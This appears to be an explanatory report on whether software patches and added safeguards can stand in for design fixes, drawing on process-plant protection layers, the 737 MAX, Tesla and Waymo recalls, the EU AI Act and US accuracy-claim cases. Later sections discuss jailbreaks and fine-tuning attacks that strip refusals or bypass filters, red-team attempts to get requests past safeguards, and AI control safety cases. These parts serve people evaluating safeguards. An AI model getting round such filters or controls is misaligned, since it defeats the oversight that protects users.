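A relief valve can jam without anyone noticing until the plant needs it. Engineers look for hidden failures with proof tests, which check at set intervals that a safeguard still works. If it fails at a rate of λ per year and the tests are *T* years apart, its average probability of failure on demand is roughly

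λ*T*/2

because a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average. A valve that fails once in 50 years and gets a test every year has a probability of 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01, as in the example. If the plant tests it only once in ten years, the probability rises to about 0.1 and most of the credit is gone.

The timing of the tests also matters. If staff test two layers on the same day, the chance that each has failed is highest just before the next test. If their failures are otherwise unrelated, the average chance that both have failed is then a third higher than the product of their separate averages.

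The formula also shows that multiplying the number of demands by the failure probability overestimates accidents when demands are frequent. Bridges and colleagues take a layer with a failure probability of 0.01, a yearly test and ten demands a year. Multiplying 10 by 0.01 gives 0.1 accidents a year. But with demands so frequent, a hidden failure soon causes an accident, so accidents happen about as often as the layer fails, which is 2 × 0.01/1, or 0.02 times a year. The failure rate is therefore a better starting point for a safeguard in constant use.

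Testing a safeguard doesn't help if people leave it disabled afterwards. In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in England and the vapour exploded. Nobody died, but 43 people suffered minor injuries and the accident cost about £1 billion. The official report, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, describes two safeguards against overfilling: a gauge that staff watched and an independent switch that should have stopped the filling automatically.

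The gauge stuck, as it had intermittently since August. The switch did not work because it lacked the padlock needed to hold it in its working position. According to Human Factors 101, a website on human error, the supplier had not explained the padlock's importance to the installer, the maintenance contractor or the depot. *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites*, from the British workplace safety regulator HSE, explains that testers raise a lever on such switches to imitate a full tank. If they don't return the lever and lock it in place, the switch may not work in normal use.

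Poor maintenance left both safeguards unreliable, even though they did not depend on the same sensor. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, adds that the depot had recently fitted a new type of switch without assessing the change, and that tanks had run for months without working switches.

Management of change is meant to prevent this. IEC (2003), the earlier edition of the process standard, already required companies to document, review and approve any change to a safety system other than a like-for-like replacement. It also required them to compare how often the system failed, and how often it had to act, with what the original analysis assumed.

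Bridges and colleagues would give no credit to a safeguard that the plant doesn't maintain well enough to meet its claimed figure. They would also reject the figure if the plant's own tests kept finding the safeguard broken. But many companies don't collect the necessary evidence. Bridges and colleagues think companies should report 20 to 100 near misses for every accident that causes a loss, but estimate that they actually report about two.

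### Errors in real studies

After Buncefield, British fuel depots submitted LOPA studies to the regulator. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of them. Many failed to show that their layers were independent, and the same level gauge or controller often appeared in more than one layer.

One company listed a failure of its tank gauge as an initiating event and then took credit for the gauge's own alarm. It also multiplied the risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, which together cut the estimated risk tenfold. The reviewers said neither factor should count, but they also thought some of the company's other figures were too pessimistic. They worked only from the submitted documents, so some apparent errors may have been gaps in the explanation.

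Only one of the 15 studies tested how far its conclusion depended on its assumptions.

The regulator and industry published joint guidance in 2009, but Chambers and Pearson found similar mistakes in the next round of studies. In one, a second operator checked the first operator's reading of the tank level. The analyst gave each operator a 1 in 1,000 chance of error and multiplied the two chances to get 1 in a million. But colleagues at the same site are likely to make related mistakes, and according to the guidance, a second check may add little or nothing. The regulator's specialists considered 1 in 1,000 very low even for one operator.

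These reviews cover one type of site in one country, so they can't show how common the errors are elsewhere. Bridges and colleagues, who advise companies worldwide, have more often seen the opposite problem, in which companies overestimate risks and buy safety systems they don't need.

### How far to trust the result

Bridges and colleagues say that each number in an analysis can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The errors may not cancel out, because the same managers and maintenance staff look after all the layers. If their work is poor, every layer is likely to be worse than the analysis assumes.

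Bridges and colleagues illustrate this with nuclear power. They say licensing studies predicted one core meltdown per million reactor-years, which would mean 0.009 meltdowns in the world's roughly 9,000 reactor-years of operation. They count eight, or five if they include only published cases. The comparison is rough because it combines different countries and reactor designs, and outsiders can't check the three unpublished cases. But even five meltdowns would be more than 500 times the prediction.

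They conclude that a calculated risk below 0.0001 per year is "meaningless and not supportable", because human errors affecting several layers probably outweigh everything else at that point. With full credit for both layers, the example plant's result is exactly at this limit. They suggest using the method to compare ways of reducing a risk, without putting much faith in the numbers.

### Software faults and sabotage

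A probability of failure on demand suits parts that wear out at random, but software doesn't wear out. A program with a bug fails whenever the conditions that trigger the bug occur, so distribution shift can make a measured failure rate out of date. Repeating last year's test won't reveal a bug that the test missed, and a second copy of the program will fail on the same input, as would a second copy of an AI checker.

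Engineers call these systematic failures. IEC acknowledges that many of their causes "can only be assessed qualitatively", despite the precise-looking bands for integrity levels. For software, the standard therefore regulates how people specify, write, check and change it. Each requirement must be testable and traceable to the original hazard analysis. Developers must consider how the program will monitor itself and what it should do if a sensor reading freezes or goes out of range. Any other software that could interfere with a safety function must meet the same requirements as that function. An integrity level for software is thus largely a judgement that its developers worked carefully enough, and a much weaker indication of how often the program will fail.

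Sabotage makes the calculation invalid in a different way, because an attacker can disable several layers together at the worst moment. Someone who gained control of the example plant's network might falsify the pressure reading and switch off the interlock at the same time. The relief valve would still work if it is purely mechanical.

The process standard covers attacks in a separate security risk assessment, which must describe the measures against each threat and determine whether the plant needs more protection. According to the standard, the plant's owner, not the supplier, usually has the information for this assessment, so the owner may be responsible for it.

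## What happened when regulators accepted software fixes for design hazards?

Regulators have accepted software fixes for design hazards in aircraft and cars, with mixed results. Boeing added software to its 737 MAX airliner to compensate for the effects of larger engines, and that software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. In November 2020, the US aviation regulator cleared the aircraft to fly again with a much improved version of the same software. Tesla added driver alerts to about two million cars, and within five months the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into the remedy.

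### Larger engines and a lighter control column

The 737 MAX has larger and more powerful engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward because of their size. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), this made the control column lighter to pull than the regulations allow in some tight manoeuvres and when the aircraft approached a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Airliners don't normally fly in these conditions, but the rules cover them because a light column makes it easier to raise the nose too far.

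Boeing met the requirement with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is high while the pilot is flying by hand with the wing flaps up, MCAS moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. This gives the column the heavier feel that the rules require. MCAS extended a system that already adjusted the stabilizer automatically on the 737 NG.

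The 737 MAX needed an added system, MCAS, to meet the FAA's certification rules. Official accounts differ on how serious the underlying problem was. The FAA describes it in terms of how the control column feels, while the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says the new engines made the aircraft aerodynamically unstable in critical situations.

### One sensor and an assumed reaction

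The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a falsely high reading from one was enough to make the original MCAS push the nose down. The pilot could move the stabilizer back with an electric switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, whatever its current position. If each command moved it two units and the pilot reversed only one before the next, it would be five units out of place after five rounds. If enough uncorrected movement built up, the pilot could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

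Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to recognize the problem and correct it. FlightGlobal reported that after the crashes, the company at first defended the design by saying pilots could disable MCAS with the established procedure for a stabilizer that moves by itself. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the pilots in the two crashes had not responded as the assessment assumed, and that Boeing had not properly considered how several alerts at once might affect them. The FAA's guidance was partly responsible because, as the NTSB noted, it let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on multiple alerts.

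The false sensor reading that activated MCAS also caused other confusing effects in the cockpit, so an analyst applying the chemical industry's independence rule might have given the pilots little or no credit as a safeguard.

An alert for differing readings from the two sensors might have helped, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator. Boeing had meant the alert to be standard on every 737 MAX.

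### The order between the crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that a repair had left the aircraft's replacement sensor miscalibrated and that nobody had noticed.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered pilots to use a revised procedure if the stabilizer began to move by itself. It also told Boeing to address the software. The FAA described the order as an interim action, but like Boeing's original assessment, it relied on pilots responding quickly and correctly.

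Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed four months later, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after satellite data and wreckage pointed to a link between the two accidents.

### What Boeing had to change

The 737 MAX kept its engines and airframe, but the FAA required changes to software and other equipment, pilot procedures and training, and maintenance instructions. The table lists the main technical changes.

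| Weakness | Original aircraft | Revised aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on one sensor | One false reading could activate MCAS | MCAS compares two sensors and does not use their readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repeated commands | MCAS could act again after each correction by the pilot | MCAS acts once, and cannot act again until the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
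| Size of the movement | Commands could add up until the column was not enough to control the nose | MCAS stops while the column still gives the pilots enough control |
| Sensor disagreement alert | Worked only with an optional indicator | Works on every aircraft |
| Rare flight computer fault | Pilots had to react in time | A monitor across the flight computers detects and stops false stabilizer commands |

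Boeing also added or revised eight emergency procedures. US airline pilots had to complete special training, including simulator practice with MCAS failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020).

Most importantly, the FAA stopped accepting safety assessments in which safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure depended on how quickly the pilots carried out an emergency procedure. The pilots became a backup to the limits built into the software.

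A system that compares two sensors needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. The revised MCAS doesn't act in that case, so the pilot loses the heavier feel that Boeing added it to provide. The FAA and Boeing therefore tested the aircraft's basic stall behaviour with and without MCAS, and found that it met the rules both ways. The hospital can't assume that WardAssist would also be acceptable without its dose checker. If the checker shut down after a fault and the assistant went on answering, the rate of wrong doses could rise towards the bare model's 1 in 100. To fail safely, the assistant would have to withhold doses until the checker was working again.

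The comparison also can't catch a common-cause failure, such as a repair shop miscalibrating both sensors by the same amount. The FAA dealt with part of this risk through maintenance. The sensor's repair manual now requires a final independent check, and airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft before it returned to service. WardAssist has a similar weakness if its dose checker uses the same handbook as the model, because a dose misprinted there would pass the check.

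The 737 MAX offers evidence for both sides of the argument about patches. The FAA had strong reasons to be cautious, yet it accepted better software without requiring a new airframe, so added protection can be an adequate remedy even when a design change created the need for it. But the FAA had also accepted the first version of the software, and approving the second took more than 22 months and 60,000 hours of FAA work, including the review of more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests. A patch that must meet this standard is no longer a quick or cheap alternative to redesign.

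### More alerts for Tesla drivers

Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic, but the driver still has to supervise it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated cases where drivers didn't and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

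In December 2023, Tesla recalled an estimated 2,031,220 cars. Its recall notice said that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's finding that poor driver monitoring had led to crashes, but agreed to add warnings through an over-the-air software update.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, sets out the five parts of the update:

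- an optional way to switch Autopilot on with one pull of the control stalk, meant to make it clearer to drivers whether automatic steering was on
- stricter attention requirements when a car approached traffic lights or signs off the highway
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot came on
- a one-week suspension from Autopilot after three or five forced shutdowns for inattention, depending on whether the cabin camera was available
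- larger and more prominent alerts on two of the models

Most of these measures warn or monitor the driver rather than removing the hazard. The problem listed in the letter was that drivers could use Autopilot off the highway, and the second measure still allowed this under stricter supervision. Blocking Autopilot on those roads would have placed higher in the design-first ranking.

### Twenty crashes without a rate

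NHTSA opened its inquiry into the remedy on 25 April 2024, after 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In nine of them, the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Six involved a loss of control on a slippery road. In the other five, the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. The opening record lists no injuries in the 20 crashes.

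These crashes show that the update did not eliminate the hazard, but not whether it reduced the hazard. Measuring a reduction requires crash rates, so NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven on Autopilot each week, with and without the update. Even with those rates, chance could explain a sizable difference. Suppose cars without the update had 30 crashes and cars with it had 20 over the same distance, a third fewer. If the update had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in five.

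Tesla's other updates make the recall's effect harder to measure. Outside the recall, the company released one update to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, where tyres lose their grip on a wet road, and another for high-speed collisions in turn lanes. Any later drop in wet-road crashes might have had nothing to do with the recall's driver alerts. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had left these updates out of the recall.

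NHTSA's tests gave more direct evidence against one part of the remedy. With the cabin camera obscured, its engineers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. This result doesn't show how well the update worked when the camera had a clear view of the driver, but an inattentive driver could cover the camera.

Drivers could also easily avoid the one-pull control. On cars that received the update after sale, it was off by default, and drivers had to turn it on in a menu. NHTSA's engineers found that they could change the setting while driving. After the recall, Tesla also altered the monitoring that follows activation, including its sensitivity, so the measure under investigation did not stay entirely the same.

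By January 2026, 2,007,492 cars had the update, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Reaching so many cars is an advantage of over-the-air software, but a car counts as remedied even if its owner has never turned on the one-pull control. NHTSA had therefore asked separately how many cars had that feature active each week.

As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion, more than two and a half years after it opened the inquiry. How well the remedy works is still unknown, even though its installation is almost complete.

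### A fully installed fix for school buses

Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove past it. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 and said all had received corrected software by mid-November. But Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew about happened after that. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 cars.

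The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Later changes may have solved the problem, but the period includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run, and a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone issuing a citation.

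Waymo's software drives the car, so correcting it could be closer to a training fix than to an added alert. This case therefore doesn't count against patches in particular, since changing the main system can also fail to remove a fault. Neither Waymo's announcement that every car had the new software nor Tesla's installation figures proved that the fixes worked.

### When NHTSA closes an inquiry

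Some software fixes have satisfied NHTSA. It closed its investigation of Tesla's "Actually Smart Summon", which lets owners move their cars by remote control, after Tesla improved the software. According to heise's *Tesla's remote control function*, the updates made the cars better at detecting obstacles, recognizing a blocked camera and responding to moving objects such as gates. They were also meant to reduce errors caused by snow or condensation on the cameras.

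These changes addressed the causes of collisions and did not depend on the owner noticing a larger warning. That may help explain why this case ended better than the Autopilot recall, though moving a car by remote control is also much easier to make safe than supervised driving on public roads. The closure is weaker evidence than a measured fall in crashes would be.

A closed case may also be weak evidence that a fix worked. In July 2026, NHTSA ended a four-year investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had seen little evidence of danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). A developer would be wrong to cite that closure as proof of an effective remedy, because the hazard itself appeared small.

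### Testing the people as well as the software

The revised MCAS had much stronger evidence behind it than the Autopilot alerts, partly because investigators had learned to distrust assumptions about how people would react. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman on the two accidents: "The crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed." For the revised aircraft, Boeing and the FAA ran simulator tests with airline crews, choosing pilots with different levels of experience to represent those who would fly it. After the Autopilot recall, NHTSA had to ask Tesla whether it had tested the new alerts on people or calculated how many crashes they should prevent.

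The hospital would face the same question if it relied on pharmacists to catch doses that WardAssist marked as doubtful. It could test this by planting wrong doses and counting how many the pharmacists caught. The test should include busy shifts with several alerts on the screen, since pharmacists who catch every error in a quiet room may miss some on the ward.

The FAA could also keep the 737 MAX grounded until it was satisfied, whereas the recalled Teslas stayed on the road while NHTSA studied the remedy. Most software updates to AI products are closer to the Tesla case, so much of the evidence about them has to come from use. In Waymo's case, some of that evidence came from school districts that had no stake in showing that the fix worked. A hospital could similarly have its own medication safety staff record wrong doses independently of the vendor.

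## What do AI rules say about design, added safeguards and advertised accuracy?

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risk through design and development before adding safeguards, the same order as in European machinery and medical-device law. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models set no such order, but they require the measures to withstand attack. US consumer protection law leaves the choice of safeguard to the company and punishes false or unsupported advertising.

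| Rules | Where the safeguard sits | How well it works | Whether the advertised figure is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Matters, because design and development come first | Matters, because the remaining risk must be acceptable | Providers must declare accuracy in the instructions |
| AI Act and Code of Practice, general-purpose models | No ranking | Matters most | Not the main subject |
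| US consumer law | Irrelevant unless the advertising mentions it | Matters only as evidence for the claim | Matters most |

### Design first, in as far as technically feasible

The high-risk category includes AI for hiring, exam grading and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. Article 9 of the Act covers risk management for these systems. Paragraph 5, as it stands in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires the provider to

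- eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through adequate design and development
- add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks that it cannot eliminate
- give deployers information and, where appropriate, training

If WardAssist counts as a high-risk system, training its model to give fewer wrong doses would belong to the first step, and a notice telling pharmacists to verify every dose would belong to the third. The dose checker looks like a control measure from the second step, but the provider could argue that it is part of the system's design, because the Act regulates the whole AI system and not just the model's weights. Article 9 is therefore as unclear as the older safety rules about what counts as design.

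The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must also be acceptable. Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. A provider might, for example, set a limit of 1 wrong dose in 2,000 answers. Even if a patched system met that limit, its provider could still have to explain, under the first step, why it had not used a feasible training fix.

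### How lawmakers softened the proposal

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. The final Act replaced that phrase with "in as far as technically feasible". Lawmakers also limited the risks a provider must identify to known and reasonably foreseeable ones, and changed "suitable" risk management measures to "appropriate" ones.

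It is unclear how much this softened the design step. "Technically feasible" contains no reference to cost, and read literally it may be nearly as strict as "as far as possible". The European Parliament proposed adding an explicit test of reasonableness to paragraph 5, but the final text left it out. Legal scholars disagree about whether the changes let providers weigh costs against benefits.

Teichmann takes a middle position in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. He reads Article 9 as a version of the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a provider may stop reducing risk only when further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction.

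These readings can lead to different decisions. Suppose retraining would cost €300,000 and prevent harm valued at €200,000. An ordinary cost–benefit test would not require retraining. Teichmann's test probably would, because a cost 1.5 times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. If retraining cost €20 million, his test would not require it, but a literal reading of "technically feasible" still would.

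### When a training fix exists but the provider uses a patch

A provider can't easily call a training fix infeasible if competitors already use one. According to a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, risk measures should reflect the state of the art in AI (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The tyre maker Goodrich had a similar difficulty in court because its competitors were already using the stronger wire.

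The provider has a better argument if the training fix would cause other harm. Article 9 requires the provider to consider how its measures interact with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy and robustness. A training fix that reduced wrong doses but made the assistant worse at recognizing drug interactions might not be the most appropriate measure. The provider would need test results to show this, and training a better version could still be feasible.

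Nothing in the article prevents a provider from using both training and a checker. Training can't eliminate wrong doses entirely, so under the second step the provider can add a checker to catch some of those that remain.

The Act calls for less retraining when the risk comes from misuse. According to the European Commission's *Recital 65*, measures against foreseeable misuse "should not require specific additional training" by the provider, although the Act encourages providers to consider it. If WardAssist's intended purpose covers only adults, a pharmacist who asks about a child is arguably misusing it. The provider could then block such questions with a filter instead of retraining the model on children's doses. Wrong doses for adults arise in intended use, so this part of the recital doesn't apply to them. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties or exemptions of their own.

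### A hospital that cannot retrain the model

If a vendor sells WardAssist as a finished product, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is a deployer. The hospital must follow the instructions and monitor the system, but it has no duty under Article 9 to redesign it.

The hospital's duties change if it rents model M and builds WardAssist itself. The Act's definition of a provider, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes a public body that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. The hospital would then have to reduce risk through design even though it can't access the model's weights.

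Article 9 doesn't specify whether "technically feasible" means feasible for this provider or for anyone. Paragraph 3 helps the hospital somewhat, because it limits the article to risks that development, design or technical information can reasonably reduce. But the hospital could still change its design by renting a more accurate model, displaying handbook entries without rewriting them, or excluding the drugs on which the model does worst. A hospital that had compared several models before adding a checker would be in a stronger position than one that had patched the first model it tried.

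Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs. The hospital could use this agreement to ask the vendor for error rates and notice of model updates, but Article 25 doesn't oblige the vendor to retrain model M.

Under the same article, a deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. A hospital that added its own dose checker to a finished product might take on the provider's duties if the original provider had not planned for the change and the change affected the system's compliance.

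### High-risk rules from December 2027

The EU's main rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. High-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

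The delay occurred partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 9. Until the rules apply, no regulator can enforce the design step, and how strictly regulators will treat patches remains a matter of interpretation.

### General-purpose models: either kind of mitigation, if it holds

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, to test the models, including with adversarial attacks, and to assess and mitigate those risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not specify which technical tests provide meaningful evidence.

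The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show compliance in other ways. The Code's safety and security chapter focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests are therefore central to the chapter, while an ordinary dosing error is outside its main focus.

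The chapter's examples of safety mitigations include filtering training data, training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. The first two are training fixes, and the others leave the weights unchanged. The Code does not prioritize either kind.

It does require mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Providers must take into account how they release the model, so where a safeguard sits can matter indirectly. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run them without the output filter, so the filter gives little protection. Trained refusals come with the weights, but further training can remove them. If the developer offers the model only through its own API, it can keep the filter in place and refuse to fine-tune on harmful data.

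The Code also requires providers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for someone circumventing or deactivating a mitigation, so a provider can't treat a filter's success rate on a fixed set of attacks as permanent.

Emmerson and colleagues show how much the choice of test can matter. They sorted 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks into the Code's four risk categories. They then put each question to 18 models with altered wording, tone or framing, and in a simulated workplace with documents and a conversation history. One score averaged all the altered versions, and another counted only the worst answer to each question. The models' safety scores were 14 to 37 points lower in the worst case than on average.

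Some of that drop is unavoidable. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each of five versions safely would average 90%, but it would answer all five safely only 59% of the time. Some alterations also changed the request itself, as a human checker found that 83% of a sample tested the same harm as the original. Even so, the worst case is more relevant to robustness against an attacker, who can rephrase a request until one version works.

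The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to add mitigations. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission department in charge.

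### Pieces Technologies and the 1-in-100,000 claim

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. In August 2023, it announced that the software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1% (Pieces Technologies, 2023). The company attributed the low rate to several measures, including human supervision, automated prompt engineering and "adversarial AI". Supervision and prompt engineering are applied at run time. Pieces also guaranteed the rate in its contracts.

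Pieces Technologies later advertised lower rates. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* lists a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. These two limits are equal, and both are a hundred times lower than the 2023 figure.

To support a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations. Pieces had produced 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, enough for such a sample, but clinicians would need a long time to check even a small part of them against patients' records.

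The Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. His office alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. At least four large Texas hospitals were using it. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its rate correctly. The two sides settled without a court ruling on the allegations and filed the agreement for court approval in late August 2024. Paxton announced the settlement on 18 September.

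Pieces's defence depended on which errors it counted. In Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company says it developed its own system for classifying hallucinations by severity because the industry had no standard one. Even if so, a hospital can't interpret a rate of "severe" hallucinations without knowing which errors the company left out. A vendor might classify a wrong operation date in a summary as a minor error, and a surgeon might disagree. LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations" also depended on a narrow definition.

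Under the settlement, the company must

- clearly explain the metrics it uses in its advertising
- tell customers about harms and misuses that it knows of or could reasonably discover
- avoid false, misleading or unsubstantiated statements about accuracy, including how it measures it

Rangel's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (2024) and Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* describe these terms. The terms run until 2029, though Pieces says the state can end them after a year. The company paid no penalty, although the law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024).

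The settlement doesn't require Pieces to retrain its model, add a checker or reach any particular error rate. Pieces could sell the same software while advertising a higher, well-supported error rate. The settlement therefore helps hospitals choose between products but doesn't make any product safer.

Better disclosure may not be enough for readers to understand a figure. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard of safety scores. All but one said they understood what a score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

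In Europe, Article 15 of the AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to state each system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

### Federal action on accuracy claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, requires advertisers to have evidence for an objective claim before they make it. A company can therefore break the law by advertising a figure without evidence, even if later tests confirm it.

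In 2025, the FTC took action against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that tests on general-purpose content found only 53% accuracy. Workado had said it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the complaint, the model was trained to work only on academic writing. The advertised figure concealed this distribution shift from academic to general-purpose text. The FTC's final order bars the company from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence.

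DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", settled a similar case for $193,000. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. A vendor that claims its patched system is as reliable as a retrained one is making the same kind of comparison and would need to test both.

The FTC has also challenged a claim about training. IntelliVision said it had trained its facial recognition software on millions of faces. According to the FTC's 2024 complaint, it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. US consumer law can therefore be relevant to what a company advertises about how it improved its product. A developer that said it had trained a fault out of its model, when it had only added a filter, could be liable even if the error rate it advertised was accurate.

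In December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. That order concerned what users might do with the tool, so its withdrawal is weak evidence of how the FTC will treat false accuracy figures.

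## How should an auditor credit an inference-time patch?

An auditor should credit an inference-time patch only with the reduction in harm the patch itself produces, on the questions and in the configurations the safety claim covers. For a checker, this reduction depends mainly on what share of the model's own errors it misses. In experiments from 2026, checkers missed about 5% to 55% of these errors, so a checker might cut wrong answers by anywhere from about 45% to 95%.

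Published proposals for evaluating safeguards already call for much of the evidence an auditor would need. But they mostly address misuse and don't establish how much credit to give a patch against false answers.

### What existing proposals ask for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. Developers state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, list the safeguards, gather evidence (partly through third parties), plan regular reassessments, and then write a justification that this is enough. The list should include "maintenance safeguards", which keep the others effective over time. The padlock missing from the switch at the Buncefield oil depot would have been a maintenance safeguard.

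Developers can present the justification as a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two forms. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the harmful thing at all, and in a control case, that safeguards will stop it. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data could support an inability case. A patch can support only a control case, because it doesn't change the model.

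Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked through a control case in detail in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their imaginary developer pays a red team to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long each success takes. A model then uses these times to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up and how much risk remains. The AI Security Institute, which helped write the example, wanted safeguard tests to produce figures that developers could compare with a limit before release.

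The conclusion holds only if the test requests represent real ones, the safeguards tested are no stronger than those in use, and the safeguards stay in place for the whole deployment. The developer must also be able to correct a growing risk in time, which in the example means within one month.

Measuring an attacker's effort makes little sense for wrong doses, since no pharmacist is trying to get one. The supporting claims apply much better here, because the hospital also needs representative questions and a dose checker that keeps running.

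### Results with and without the safeguard

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 paper from the research group FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argued that developers should publish test results both with and without their mitigations. They compared published reports and found that OpenAI's report on its o1 model included both. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave only results with mitigations, and Anthropic's report on Claude 3.5 gave only results from a version that refused less.

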